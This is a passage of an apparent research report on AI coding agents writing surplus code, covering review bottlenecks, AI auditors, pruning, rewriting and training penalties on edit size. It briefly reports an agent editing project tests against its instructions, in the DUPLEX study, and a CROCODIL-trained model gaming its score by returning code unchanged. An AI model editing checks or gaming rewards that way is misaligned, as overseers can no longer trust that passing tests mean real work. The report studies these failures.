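Surveys suggest that the shortage of reviewers is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a company that runs events for software managers. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review cycles had slowed since adopting AI, according to 38%, while 25% said they had sped up.

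CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an obvious interest in the result. Opinions about bottlenecks are also weaker evidence than records of how long code waits. Osmani cites such records from Faros in *Agentic Code Review*, but warns that both companies sell to this market. In those records, median review time rose 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%.

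In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood the code's purpose, though not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Reviewers who read code this way are unlikely to notice a missing permission check, since even the more careful reviewers of Chromium OS usually missed such flaws.

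Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that escape into production. Organisations that don't track them may not notice if less careful reviewing lets more flaws through.

### AI as the auditor

If agents can write more code than people can read, one proposal is to have agents review it too. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. A human reviewer mostly looks at the changed lines, but an agent can also consider the rest of the file, the tests, the history of each function and the project's documentation. It can then write a fix, run the tests and keep working at any hour.

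This argument is strong because agents could help most where human reviewers are weakest. Reviewers of Chromium OS tended to miss flaws that depended on distant code or on running the program, and an agent can read that code and run the program. *The End of Code Review* also cites research in which AI reviewers detected the same categories of defect as people, but that does not show that AI reviewers catch as many defects in each category.

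In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws, many of which the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 flaws, around four-fifths of the planted flaws, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software.

DARPA put the average cost of using automated tools at about $152 per task, with each task covering a whole program or a change to one. For the same money, an engineer who costs $100 an hour and reads 400 lines an hour could read about 600 lines. A company that can't hire 16 more reviewers might easily afford to audit every change with automated tools.

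Newer models have found flaws in some of the world's most heavily examined software. *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to examine Firefox and fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found in version 150. That is about a sixth of the 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected up to 2020, although the two counts may use different rules. Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities within weeks in Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software.

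These results weaken the claim that nobody can check the added code. They also show that decades of human review had left many flaws in Firefox. But the totals don't include the number of false alarms or an estimate of the flaws the model missed, so they don't show that a program is safe once a model has examined it.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

AI review tools in everyday use have produced many comments that aren't useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and examined the AI comments on 98 that were reviewed only by AI and closed without merging. For 12 of the 13 tools, less than 60% of the comments were useful, on average. This sample probably makes the tools look worse than they are, because it includes only pull requests that were not merged.

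The same study found that projects merged 45% of pull requests with only AI review and 68% of those with only human review. This difference may be weak evidence of the quality of the AI reviews, because people may not bother to review a pull request that they don't want.

Checking false alarms takes up time that automation should save. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Suppose a tool makes 100 comments a day and half are useless. If agents write ten times as much code and the tool stays the same, people will have to check 500 useless comments a day.

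Missed flaws are harder to measure because researchers have to know about every flaw in the code. DARPA could measure misses among the flaws it planted, and all seven systems together missed about a fifth of them. A single system would miss more. Real flaws could be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

AI checkers do better when they are given specific requirements to check. Liu and colleagues had a model check agents' patches against a fixed list of 750 requirements. It agreed with human experts on 95.2% of them and disagreed on about 36. It never gave full credit to patches whose functions had the right names but no working code.

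This checker addresses only part of the problem because it is not allowed to add its own requirements. If an agent builds everything on the list and also adds a page that lets anyone reset a customer's password, the score doesn't fall. The checker can miss such flaws in surplus code because nobody wrote requirements for features they didn't request.

AI review also adds less protection if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. Suppose an agent leaves a flaw in 10% of its changes and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of changes will reach users with a flaw. If the reviewer misunderstands whatever the author misunderstood, the figure could be close to 10%. Using a different model as the reviewer should help, though models trained on similar code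 may still make some of the same mistakes.

Human review also helps a company's staff understand its code, whereas an AI audit may find the current flaws without giving them that understanding. Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the AI startup Elvex, told The New York Times that a person must review all of the company's code, because otherwise nobody would know why it broke.

### Attackers can audit too

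Attackers can run the same kind of audit on any program whose code is public, and they need less from the results than defenders do. They need only one exploitable flaw, can rule out false alarms by trying them, and don't have to write a fix that keeps the rest of the program running. Huxiu reports that Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because people could misuse its ability to find flaws.

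Once people know that a flaw exists, AI makes it easier to find. A published fix makes it easier still, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Everyone who hasn't installed the fix is then at risk.

Defenders can audit code before releasing it, which gives them a large advantage. Suppose a new version contains ten flaws, and a tool has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the developers run the tool first and repair what it finds, about two flaws remain. An attacker with the same tool will find one or two of these if the tool's misses are random, and none if it always misses the same flaws. If the developers don't run the tool, the attacker will find about eight.

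Cheap auditing makes releasing unchecked code more dangerous. It is now worth an attacker's time to search old programs that hardly anyone used to search, as well as projects that agents wrote last week. Unneeded code that an attacker can reach adds to the danger.

### Finding a flaw does not fix it

The systems in DARPA's competition were designed to both find and fix flaws, but they found flaws more easily than they fixed them. They repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found and produced patches for 11 of the 18 real ones.

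A patch from an AI tool is also more code to review. It may pass the tests and still break something else, as some of the patches in METR's study did. Merging patches unread saves time but adds code that no person has checked, while reading every patch from a tool that finds 271 flaws means reviewing 271 patches.

Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that normally updates itself, so it could fix that many flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. Volunteer projects may have neither. The Linux maintainers who received a large number of AI-generated reports deleted some of the old drivers instead of fixing them. Veracode's figures on security debt suggest that many companies are also behind on repairs.

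If AI tools audit the code, the bottleneck may move from reading it to repairing it. That would still be an improvement, because a team could start with a list of known flaws instead of a million unread lines.

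## Reducing unneeded code by instruction, review and pruning

Without retraining the model, teams can cut unneeded code by telling the agent to write less, trimming each finished patch, or cleaning up the project at regular intervals. Trimming can remove a lot of unneeded code, but it often removes needed code too.

### Asking for smaller changes

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the request. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

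The instruction nearly halved excess editing by GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, from 0.30 to 0.16. But Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess of only 0.07 without the instruction, so switching to that model would have reduced over-editing more than adding the instruction did.

Stricter wording shortened the edits further. This table shows the results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Excess edit distance | Correct repairs |
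|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The number of tasks solved differs by at most nine out of 400, so the stricter instructions had little effect on success here. The three-line limit was safe because no bug in the set needed more than two changed lines, but in ordinary work nobody knows the right limit in advance.

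### Why instructions seem to fail on whole projects

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) found little sign that instructions to keep patches small help with larger tasks. They grouped existing coding systems by whether and how their prompts ask for small patches, then measured the systems' successful patches for SWE-bench Verified. On average, systems explicitly asked for small patches changed 209% more lines than the original developers, compared with 191% more for systems with no such request and 50% more for systems whose prompts only hinted at restraint.

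This is weaker evidence than an experiment, and Luo and colleagues call the result an association. A team whose agent writes long patches has a good reason to add an instruction against them, which would make the instruction look useless even if it helped. The systems also used different models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one agent, SWE-agent, changed 276% more lines than developers did, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it changed 1,009% more.

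The tasks also differ. Zhu and colleagues gave the model one short function, so almost any extra edit departed from the original code. An agent working on a whole project has to find the places to change, and it can follow the instruction by keeping every original line but still write a long patch by adding three new files.

Finally, excess edit distance cannot go above 1, however much a model adds. The measure that Luo and colleagues used has no upper limit, so a few very long patches can account for most of its average. If 99 patches match the developer's length and one is 100 times as long, the average excess is 99%. An instruction that shortened most patches but not the longest ones would barely change that average.

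Neither study ran the same agent on the same project-level tasks with and without the instruction, which would settle the question. But when Luo and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet shorten finished patches from four systems, the average excess fell from 242% to 18%. A prompt can therefore shorten project-level patches considerably. Keeping them correct is harder, since the four systems together lost 142 of their 1,300 solutions.

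Agents also disobey instructions. *DUPLEX* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 tasks that an agent running Qwen3-Coder had failed. In at least 32 of them, the agent edited the project's tests even though its instructions forbade it. It produced a patch for 202 of the tasks, and 80% of those patches contained leftovers such as debugging scripts and generated files.

Deng and colleagues therefore added a separate clean-up stage to their own agent. However, they looked only at failures. Goel and colleagues found almost no debugging code in newer models' successful patches, so a clean-up stage may do little for patches that already work.

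### What AI laboratories advise

Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary. It rules out extra features, tidying the code around a bug fix, and error handling for situations that cannot occur. According to *Official Claude Prompting*, a third-party guide, that model tended to add extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility nobody had asked for.

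The prompt makes an exception for data at the system's boundaries, such as user input and responses from outside services, which the model should still check for security. The exception is sensible because defensive checks were the most common type of surplus code in the largest over-edits that Zhu and colleagues examined. But the agent has to know where the boundaries are. A function deep inside a program may seem safe without checks but still receive text that a stranger typed into a web form.

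More recent advice favours fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old instructions told the model to write no comments by default and no planning documents unless asked, while the new ones tell it to match the surrounding code's style, including its comment density.

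Anthropic does not say whether those evaluations measured surplus code. If they checked only whether the code worked, longer patches would not have lowered the scores. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also warns that a technique measured on one model needs testing before use on another, so the Opus 4.5 prompt may not suit a team's current model.

OpenAI had a similar experience with long instructions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team whose agents wrote an entire product. The team put all its guidance in one large file, but the file left less room for the task in the agents' context and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents.

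### Having the agent audit its own patch

If the agent has already written too much code, a team can try to remove the excess before anyone reviews it. Goel and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified patches that had passed their tests.

Stopping the agent earlier hardly reduced unneeded code. In 3,031 cases, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Reverting to the code at that point removed only 2% of the code blocks, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code.

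In a self-audit, the model receives the bug report and its own complete patch. It has to justify each block of changes and drop any block it cannot justify. It cannot run anything. For some patches, a closely related model did the audit because the original model was no longer available.

The audit removed 1,238 code blocks from 6,345 patches. By the stricter check, which also considers the developer's version, 65.7% of the removed blocks were unneeded (precision), and the audit removed 35.5% of all unneeded blocks (recall).

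Models were somewhat selective about what they dropped. Among the blocks that the tests did not need, they dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour the developer's version lacked, but only 14.7% of those that matched that version.

### Pruning with tests

The other method tries out each removal instead of asking the model about it. Like the procedure Goel and colleagues used to measure unneeded code, it reverts one block at a time and reruns tests, but it uses only tests available in real work, which are the project's existing tests and the agent's own. The finished patch must first pass these tests twice in a row. If they all pass without a block, that block stays out while the procedure tries the next one. The procedure never removes the last remaining code block.

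Pruning had a precision of 46.3% and a recall of 67.3%. This is what those percentages mean for a set of patches with 100 unneeded blocks:

| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Unneeded blocks left | Needed blocks removed | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35 | 65 | 19 | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 67 | 33 | 78 | 89.1% |
| Removing only what both would remove | 27 | 73 | 13 | 98.3% |

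Pruning removes almost twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but it also removes more needed blocks than unneeded ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to pruning, because the two methods ran on different sets of patches and the pruned set had a smaller share of unneeded code. With the self-audit's mix, pruning would remove roughly 52 needed blocks instead of 78, still far more than the 19 the self-audit removes.

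The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. Of the 2,495 patches it covers, 1,468 had only one code block, so the procedure could not change them. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027, more than a quarter of which stopped solving the task. By comparison, the self-audit broke at most about 7% of the patches it changed.

Most of the needed blocks that pruning removed did something no available test checked. Suppose a user asks for a login page that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. If no test enters a wrong password ten times, pruning will delete the lock and every test will still pass. Debloating tools also delete needed code when it never ran in their examples.

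The agent's own tests made pruning much safer. With only the project's existing tests, pruning the same patches removed about 3.5 needed blocks for every unneeded one. A team that wants to discard the agent's tests to save reading time should therefore prune the code first.

Those tests can also prevent surplus code from being removed. If an agent adds an option nobody requested and writes a test for it, removing the option makes the test fail. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues, the agents' tests kept 23% of the unneeded blocks in place.

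Pruning also applies to few patches. Only 37% of the successful patches had a usable test command, and only 15% had both that and more than one code block. For unattended use, the self-audit is better than pruning because it does much less damage. A reviewer could still use pruning to find possible removals, but would have to reject about half of them.

### Rewriting the finished patch

Self-audit and pruning can only remove whole blocks of code. Luo and colleagues built a tool, RECAP, that rewrites the patch instead. In one of their examples, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical blocks, and RECAP replaced them with a single loop that did the same thing.

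RECAP leaves the coding agent unchanged and adds a second, smaller model, which uses the bug report and the relevant code to write a shorter version of the finished patch. A team can rewrite every patch, rewrite only those that a judging model considers safe to change, or rewrite every patch and go back to the original if the new one fails the tests.

Luo and colleagues trained the second model on long patches paired with good short versions. They made most of these pairs by having GPT-5.2 add unneeded code to developers' concise patches. They also included some patches with no unneeded code, so that the model would learn to leave a good patch unchanged.

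RECAP was tested on patches from four coding systems that had each attempted the same 500 tasks. The totals and averages below are calculated from the reported results for each system.

| Method | Average excess over the developer's patch | Tasks solved, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 242% | 1,300 |
| RECAP, rewriting every patch | 4% | 1,328 |
| RECAP with a judging model | 10% | 1,333 |
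| RECAP with tests | 19% | 1,415 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 18% | 1,158 |
| AdaPatcher | 106% | 1,016 |
| PRepair | 156% | 976 |
| Atomizer | 294% | 526 |

SWE-agent accounts for much of the drop from 242% to 4%, because its patches initially had an average excess of 691%. The other three systems' patches still went from 93% larger than the developers' patches, on average, to slightly smaller.

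The other methods lost solutions for different reasons. Atomizer splits a patch with several purposes into parts, and the part it extracts often lacks code that the fix needs. AdaPatcher and PRepair were designed to repair single functions. They also worked without the finished patch and had to solve each task again from the bug report and the code. Their losses therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the risk of shortening a patch.

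Claude 4.5 Sonnet was given the patch, so it is the fairest comparison. Its losses suggest that a capable model can shorten code without identifying which parts the fix depends on. RECAP's own model had the same problem halfway through training. After training only on examples of shortening, it solved an average of 276 tasks per system, down from 293 before training. Luo and colleagues then trained it to prefer the developers' patches over its own worse attempts, which raised the average to 332.

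When RECAP rewrote every patch, it broke 93 of the 1,300 correct ones (7%) and repaired 121 incorrect ones, for a small net gain. Luo and colleagues take the repairs as a sign that surplus code can cause failures. But the second model sees the bug report and can correct the fix, so some of the gain may come from having another try at the bug.

Running the tests prevents only the breakages that the tests cover. In this experiment, RECAP used the same tests that decided whether a task counted as solved, so it could not turn a solved task into an unsolved one. A company working on a new feature would not have such tests, and a rewritten patch could pass the company's existing tests while lacking a permission check.

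### Scheduled clean-up and size limits

Some unneeded code, such as five versions of the same helper function, becomes visible only after many patches. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes dealt with this by cleaning up code routinely. In five months, its agents wrote about a million lines of code, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first and seven by the end, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

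People could review the pull requests but did not have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. Reading a million lines at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, about the entire working time of three engineers over those five months.

The team found that its agents copied the project's existing patterns, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they could not keep pace. They then wrote rules, such as using shared functions instead of new one-off helpers and checking the format of data where it enters the system. Agents now search the project regularly for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to correct it. Lopopolo reports that a person can review most of these in under a minute.

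Specific rules should work better than open-ended requests to improve the code. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, open-ended requests led agents to keep adding to programs that were already clean. But Lopopolo's report is one team's account of its own project. It gives no count of vulnerabilities, or of duplicated or unneeded lines before and after the clean-up routine began. The clean-up also produces more changes to check.

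The same team sometimes chose to write more code. It had an agent build a replacement for a small open-source tool because the agent could then inspect and test all of the code. This also removed a dependency on outside code.

The team also used an automatic check to limit file size. The error message for an overlong file includes instructions for fixing it. The limit can keep files readable, but an agent can comply by splitting one 2,000-line file into four of 500 lines, which leaves just as much code to audit.

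A limit on the size of pull requests has a similar weakness, since an agent can submit a 1,000-line change as five changes of 200 lines. Reviewers might still catch more flaws in the smaller changes, because Chromium OS reviewers missed more security defects in changes that touched more directories. The closest experiment to a size limit is the three-line instruction that Zhu and colleagues tried, in which the agent had nowhere else to put the extra code. To reduce the total, a project would have to limit the lines written for each task and let a person approve exceptions, which Lopopolo does not report trying.

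## Training agents to make smaller changes

Instructions, pruning and size limits don't change the model, so a team has to apply them to every task. Training can change what the model writes by default. Several groups have added edit size to the training score, and in the experiments that measured edit size, the trained models usually made smaller edits. But nearly all of these experiments used small models and single functions. A badly chosen penalty on edit size can also teach a model to do too little.

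### What a score based on tests alone teaches

Most of these groups used group-relative reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task several times. A program scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. The standard version, GRPO, also divides this difference by the spread of the group's scores.

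Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a 100-token function. Two fail the tests, one passes with a one-token fix, and one passes with the same fix plus 100 tokens of new checks. If attempts are scored only on the tests, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both passing attempts are 0.5 above average, so training encourages the long repair as much as the short one. If all four attempts pass, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them however much they differ in length.

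In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy improved but the edits became much larger. In the worst case, the number of changed lines was more than 60% of the number in the original program. The researchers attribute the larger edits to the models making large changes to hit on a correct solution instead of locating the bug.

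They also trained the same models with a penalty for large edits, a method they call PRepair. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion parameters. A "small" repair changes no more lines than the known fix.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
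| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Before training, about two-thirds of the correct Verilog repairs were small. Rewarding only correctness cut that share to one in eight, while adding the size penalty raised it to 99% with no loss of accuracy. The 99% probably overstates the method's effect. The training and test programs came from the same Verilog collection, and models had planted the bugs in both, so the trained model may have partly learned to undo that sort of bug. But people planted the bugs in the Python test, and 90% of the correct repairs there were also small.

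### Subtracting the excess

Zhu and colleagues, who measured over-editing on single functions, also trained models to avoid it. Their score uses the excess edit distance, which is how much more of the code a model changed than the smallest fix did:

**score = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests**

**score = −0.2, if it fails**

In the earlier example, the short repair scores 0.1 and each failure scores −0.2. The long repair has an excess of about 0.5, so it scores −0.4. The group's average is −0.175, so the short repair is well above average, the failures are just below and the long repair is far below. Training now discourages the long correct repair more strongly than the failed ones.

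A correct repair scores below a failure if its excess is above 0.3. In a 100-token function with a one-token fix, adding about 44 extra tokens, or roughly four lines, is enough to reach that point. The rule is harsh but does no harm on these tasks, because Zhu and colleagues planted the bugs and knew that no repair needed four extra lines. With an ordinary bug report, nobody knows in advance whether the repair will need them.

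They used the score to train a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each, and compared the result with three other kinds of training:

- **Supervised training** showed the model the smallest repair for each program.
- **Supervised training on selected repairs** had the model write eight repairs per program, then trained it on the three smallest that passed.
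- **Preference training** paired the smallest passing repair with the largest and trained the model to favour the smallest.

They then tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 unfamiliar kinds, such as swapping "min" and "max". The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming ability.

| Training method | Correct, familiar bugs | Correct, unfamiliar bugs | Excess edit distance, unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench |
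|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 32.6% |
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, selected repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug. The model then fixed nearly all the familiar kinds but fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones, and it lost much of its general programming ability. Reinforcement learning led to about half as much excess change as the two other methods that worked on unfamiliar bugs, and it was the only method that did not reduce general programming ability.

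In a separate comparison with exactly one bug per program, the untrained model solved 74.5% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning it solved 75.3%, with an excess of 0.024. Preference training cut the excess further, to 0.013, but the model then solved only 64%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried different scores for the reinforcement learning. With a score for correctness alone, the model solved 73.5% of the unfamiliar cases and left an excess of 0.189, almost four times as much as with the full score. With a score for small edits alone, it did nearly as well as with the full score, solving 77.5% with an excess of 0.070. This version presumably still gave failures −0.2, since otherwise the model would have scored best by returning the buggy code untouched. The researchers attribute its success to their task design, in which the smallest edit is also correct.

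Training a small add-on to the model's weights gave almost the same result as retraining the whole model, with 79.7% of tasks solved and an excess of 0.051. This suggests that the model could mostly make small edits already and needed training to do so by default. Developers could also switch off the add-on for tasks that call for large changes, such as restructuring a program.

The training carried over to real bugs in Java projects, although it used only planted bugs in Python. The four-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35, and a 14-billion-parameter model's shrank by only 14%, from 40 to 34.5. The share of bugs each model fixed fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both models fixed fewer than one bug in six, so the averages may come from few repairs.

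### Multiplying correctness by similarity

In many projects, a model edits code that another model wrote. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CROCODIL*, using functions from open-source Rust projects. They had five models write their own versions of the functions and checked those versions with tests. Each model then edited every version to make a change that a developer had made in a pull request.

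The four models with publicly available weights made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The models did not all succeed in writing the same functions, so some of the difference could come from the tasks. If it comes from authorship, a team that switches between models will get larger edits than one that uses a single model.

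Zhong and colleagues then trained the heaviest editor, Olmo3 7B, using this score:

**score = test score × similarity score**

**test score = 0.2 if the code builds + 0.4 × share of old tests passed + 0.4 × share of new tests passed**

**similarity score = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size)**

The old tests are the ones the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are the ones it failed before the edit. Edit size is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1), so changing twice as many characters and twice as many lines makes an edit count as about four times as large. The table gives the score for four possible outputs.

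| What the model returns | Test score | Similarity score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit of the developer's size | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unchanged code that builds and passes the old tests | 0.6 | About 1 | About 0.6 |
| Correct edit four times the developer's size | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Code that does not build | 0 | Any | 0 |

Doing nothing can therefore score higher than doing the task. The two break even when a correct edit has roughly 40% more characters and 40% more lines than the developer's, which counts as about twice the size. The risk of failure makes doing nothing even more attractive. If failed attempts don't build, a model that makes edits of the developer's size has to succeed about 80% of the time to average 0.6. The untrained Olmo3 7B produced code that built only about a third of the time.

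After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues think the similarity score made it more likely to leave code unchanged when it could not complete the task. That is consistent with how the score is calculated, but determining how much training increased the rate would require the untrained model's rate for comparison.

The 0.6 is also the most an unchanged function could earn. Only about 32% of the unchanged outputs built (calculated from the published percentages), probably because the rest of the pull request had changed the code around the function. The others earned nothing. But the untrained model's edits on the same tasks built only 25% of the time, so leaving the code alone was a reasonable choice for a model this weak. In practice, an unchanged function is at least easy to notice, because the new feature will be missing.

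When a pull request renamed something, the trained model also often failed to replace the old name throughout the function. One task required changing the error type LexError to Reject. The untrained model made the replacement, while the trained one kept LexError and added something unrelated.

The score did not directly favour this mistake, since code that refers to a removed name normally doesn't build and earns 0. More likely, the model learned a general habit of leaving names alone and applied it where it should not have. Such missed updates could matter for security if a project replaces an unsafe function with a safe one and some code keeps using the old version. If the old function no longer existed, a Rust build would usually fail, but in Python the mistake might go unnoticed until the line ran.

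Training roughly halved the size of the model's edits, but part of that reduction came from tasks where the model failed or did nothing. On tasks that both the original and trained versions solved, the average edit shrank from 93 characters to 74 on code written by one model and from 157 to 106 on code written by another. On a third model's code it hardly changed, going from 94 to 96, although the trained version still scored better on a scale that compares each edit with other models' edits to the same task.

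The trained model also solved more tasks in code written by every model except itself. For example, it passed all the tests on 20.9% of the tasks in Claude Haiku 4.5's code, up from 12.4%. But Zhong and colleagues did not train a version on the test score alone, so the improvement could come from practice at passing tests rather than from the size penalty.

The study compared the training with a strict prompt that told the untrained model to change only what the edit required and to leave the control flow, names and error handling alone where possible. With this prompt, average edit size fell slightly for code written by three of the models and rose for code written by the other two. The share of tasks solved also rose for some and fell for others.

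This result seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that an instruction to preserve the original code reduced excess editing in all 50 settings they tried. But most of those settings used much stronger models, and a small model may be worse at following such an instruction. The failed prompt is a good reason to train Olmo3 7B, but it shouldn't stop developers from asking stronger models for small changes.

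### Gentler penalties and learning to copy

Ke and colleagues' penalty is much milder than the other two. It ranks the correct repairs in each group by edit size and penalizes the largest most. In the best-performing version, a correct repair scores between 0.95 and 1, however large the edit, and a failure scores 0.

Such a small penalty can still have a large effect because GRPO divides the differences between scores by their spread. When every attempt passes, the scores differ only because of size, and the division magnifies those differences. Raising the maximum penalty from 5% to 25% lowered the share of Python repairs that were correct from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share that were both correct and small from 81.6% to 77.9%.

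Ke and colleagues also turned off the penalty for any group in which fewer than 80% of attempts were correct, so that the model would learn to solve a task before learning to solve it briefly. With the 5% penalty, this precaution made little difference.

*BoostAPR* indirectly applies a size penalty to patches for whole projects. It scores each patch for applying cleanly and passing tests, then subtracts a penalty that grows with patch size up to a limit. A second model learns to predict this score from the patch alone, and the repair model trains on those predictions. Beyond the limit, extra lines don't increase the penalty, so it gives the model no incentive to shorten its longest patches slightly.

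*BoostAPR* reports that its trained model solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 17.8% before training. The paper compares many versions of the method but none without the penalty on patch size, so it is unclear whether the penalty made patches smaller.

Supervised training can also discourage over-editing by giving more weight to the code that should stay the same. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) matched 1,535 buggy programs with their corrected versions to find the tokens that appear in both. They doubled the weight of those tokens in training, which increased the penalty for failing to copy them. With the extra weight, one small model fixed 10.1% of real Java bugs, up from 8.3% without it, and its average edit fell from 111 characters to 81.

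Quadrupling the weight undid most of the benefit. The fix rate was 8.2%, and the average edit was 107 characters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model then focused on copying and learned too little about what to change.

Differences in training data may explain why supervised training worked for Yang and colleagues but gave Zhu and colleagues poor results. Zhu and colleagues' programs contained a short list of mechanical mistakes, which a model can memorise. Yang and colleagues used repairs to programming exercises and contest problems, where the mistakes were probably more varied. They also retrained only a small add-on to the model, which may have limited how much it forgot.

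*Less Is More* (2025) describes AdaPatcher, an earlier method that first locates the bug and then uses preference training to encourage small repairs. When Zhu and colleagues tried the preference step on their own tasks, it solved 71.8% of the unfamiliar cases with an excess of 0.064. Reinforcement learning solved more of those cases with a lower excess.

### Whole projects, reuse and deletion

Most of these methods train a model to repair one function whose location is given. A coding agent has to find the right place in a project and often build something new. A size penalty may not work as well for agents, since the models that solved more of Goel and colleagues' longer tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

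None of these scores gives credit for reusing existing code or deleting unneeded code. Some discourage both, because they measure how much a model changes and not how long the program becomes. Suppose an agent has to add a second login page that works almost like the first. Copying the 40-line login routine changes 40 lines and makes the program 40 lines longer. Moving the shared part into one function that both pages call might change 80 lines, counting moved lines, but make the program only 10 lines longer.

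A penalty on edit size favours copying code over refactoring it, because the penalty counts deleted lines as well as added ones. It would therefore treat the removal of 500 dead lines as a very large edit. A score based on the length of the finished program would avoid this problem, but it would also reward an agent for deleting features that no test covers.

Another option would be to score how well an agent completes later tasks that build on its own earlier code, as in SlopCodeBench. Training this way would take a lot of compute, since each attempt would involve several tasks instead of one.

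Companies have published little about training agents to make smaller changes. Anthropic's prompting guides and OpenAI's account of a product that its agents wrote cover instructions and project rules, so they do not show whether either company scores edit size in training. Training could explain why Claude Opus 4.7 over-edited much less than GPT-5.5 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured only the models' output and cannot identify the cause.

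One company, aiXcoder, reports using a model trained to avoid unwanted changes. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a small model that merges a larger model's snippet into a file. Its score starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each wrong line in the part it should change and 0.35 for each line it wrongly changes elsewhere, with a minimum of 0. Three wrongly changed lines elsewhere are enough to bring the score to that minimum.

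This version merged 93.8% of the test cases correctly, slightly fewer than a version with ordinary supervised training (94.4%). It can prevent accidental damage to the rest of a file, but it does not reduce surplus code in the snippet, because a correct merge includes any unneeded lines the larger model wrote.

### How size penalties can misfire

The failures researchers have observed are mostly cases where the model changed too little. The model trained with CROCODIL left code unchanged and missed renames. Too strong a penalty in PRepair and too much emphasis on copying in *PAFT* both reduced the number of correct repairs. These mistakes are relatively easy to detect when tests cover the requested change.

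A penalty on total size could also discourage tests, which make up most of the lines agents change on SWE-bench Verified. *BoostAPR*'s penalty appears to cover the whole patch, so a 50-line test would incur the same penalty as 50 lines of product code and add no reward, because the benchmark uses its own tests. Nobody has reported this effect. The other methods train models to return a single function or file, which leaves little opportunity to write tests. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving test files out of the size count.

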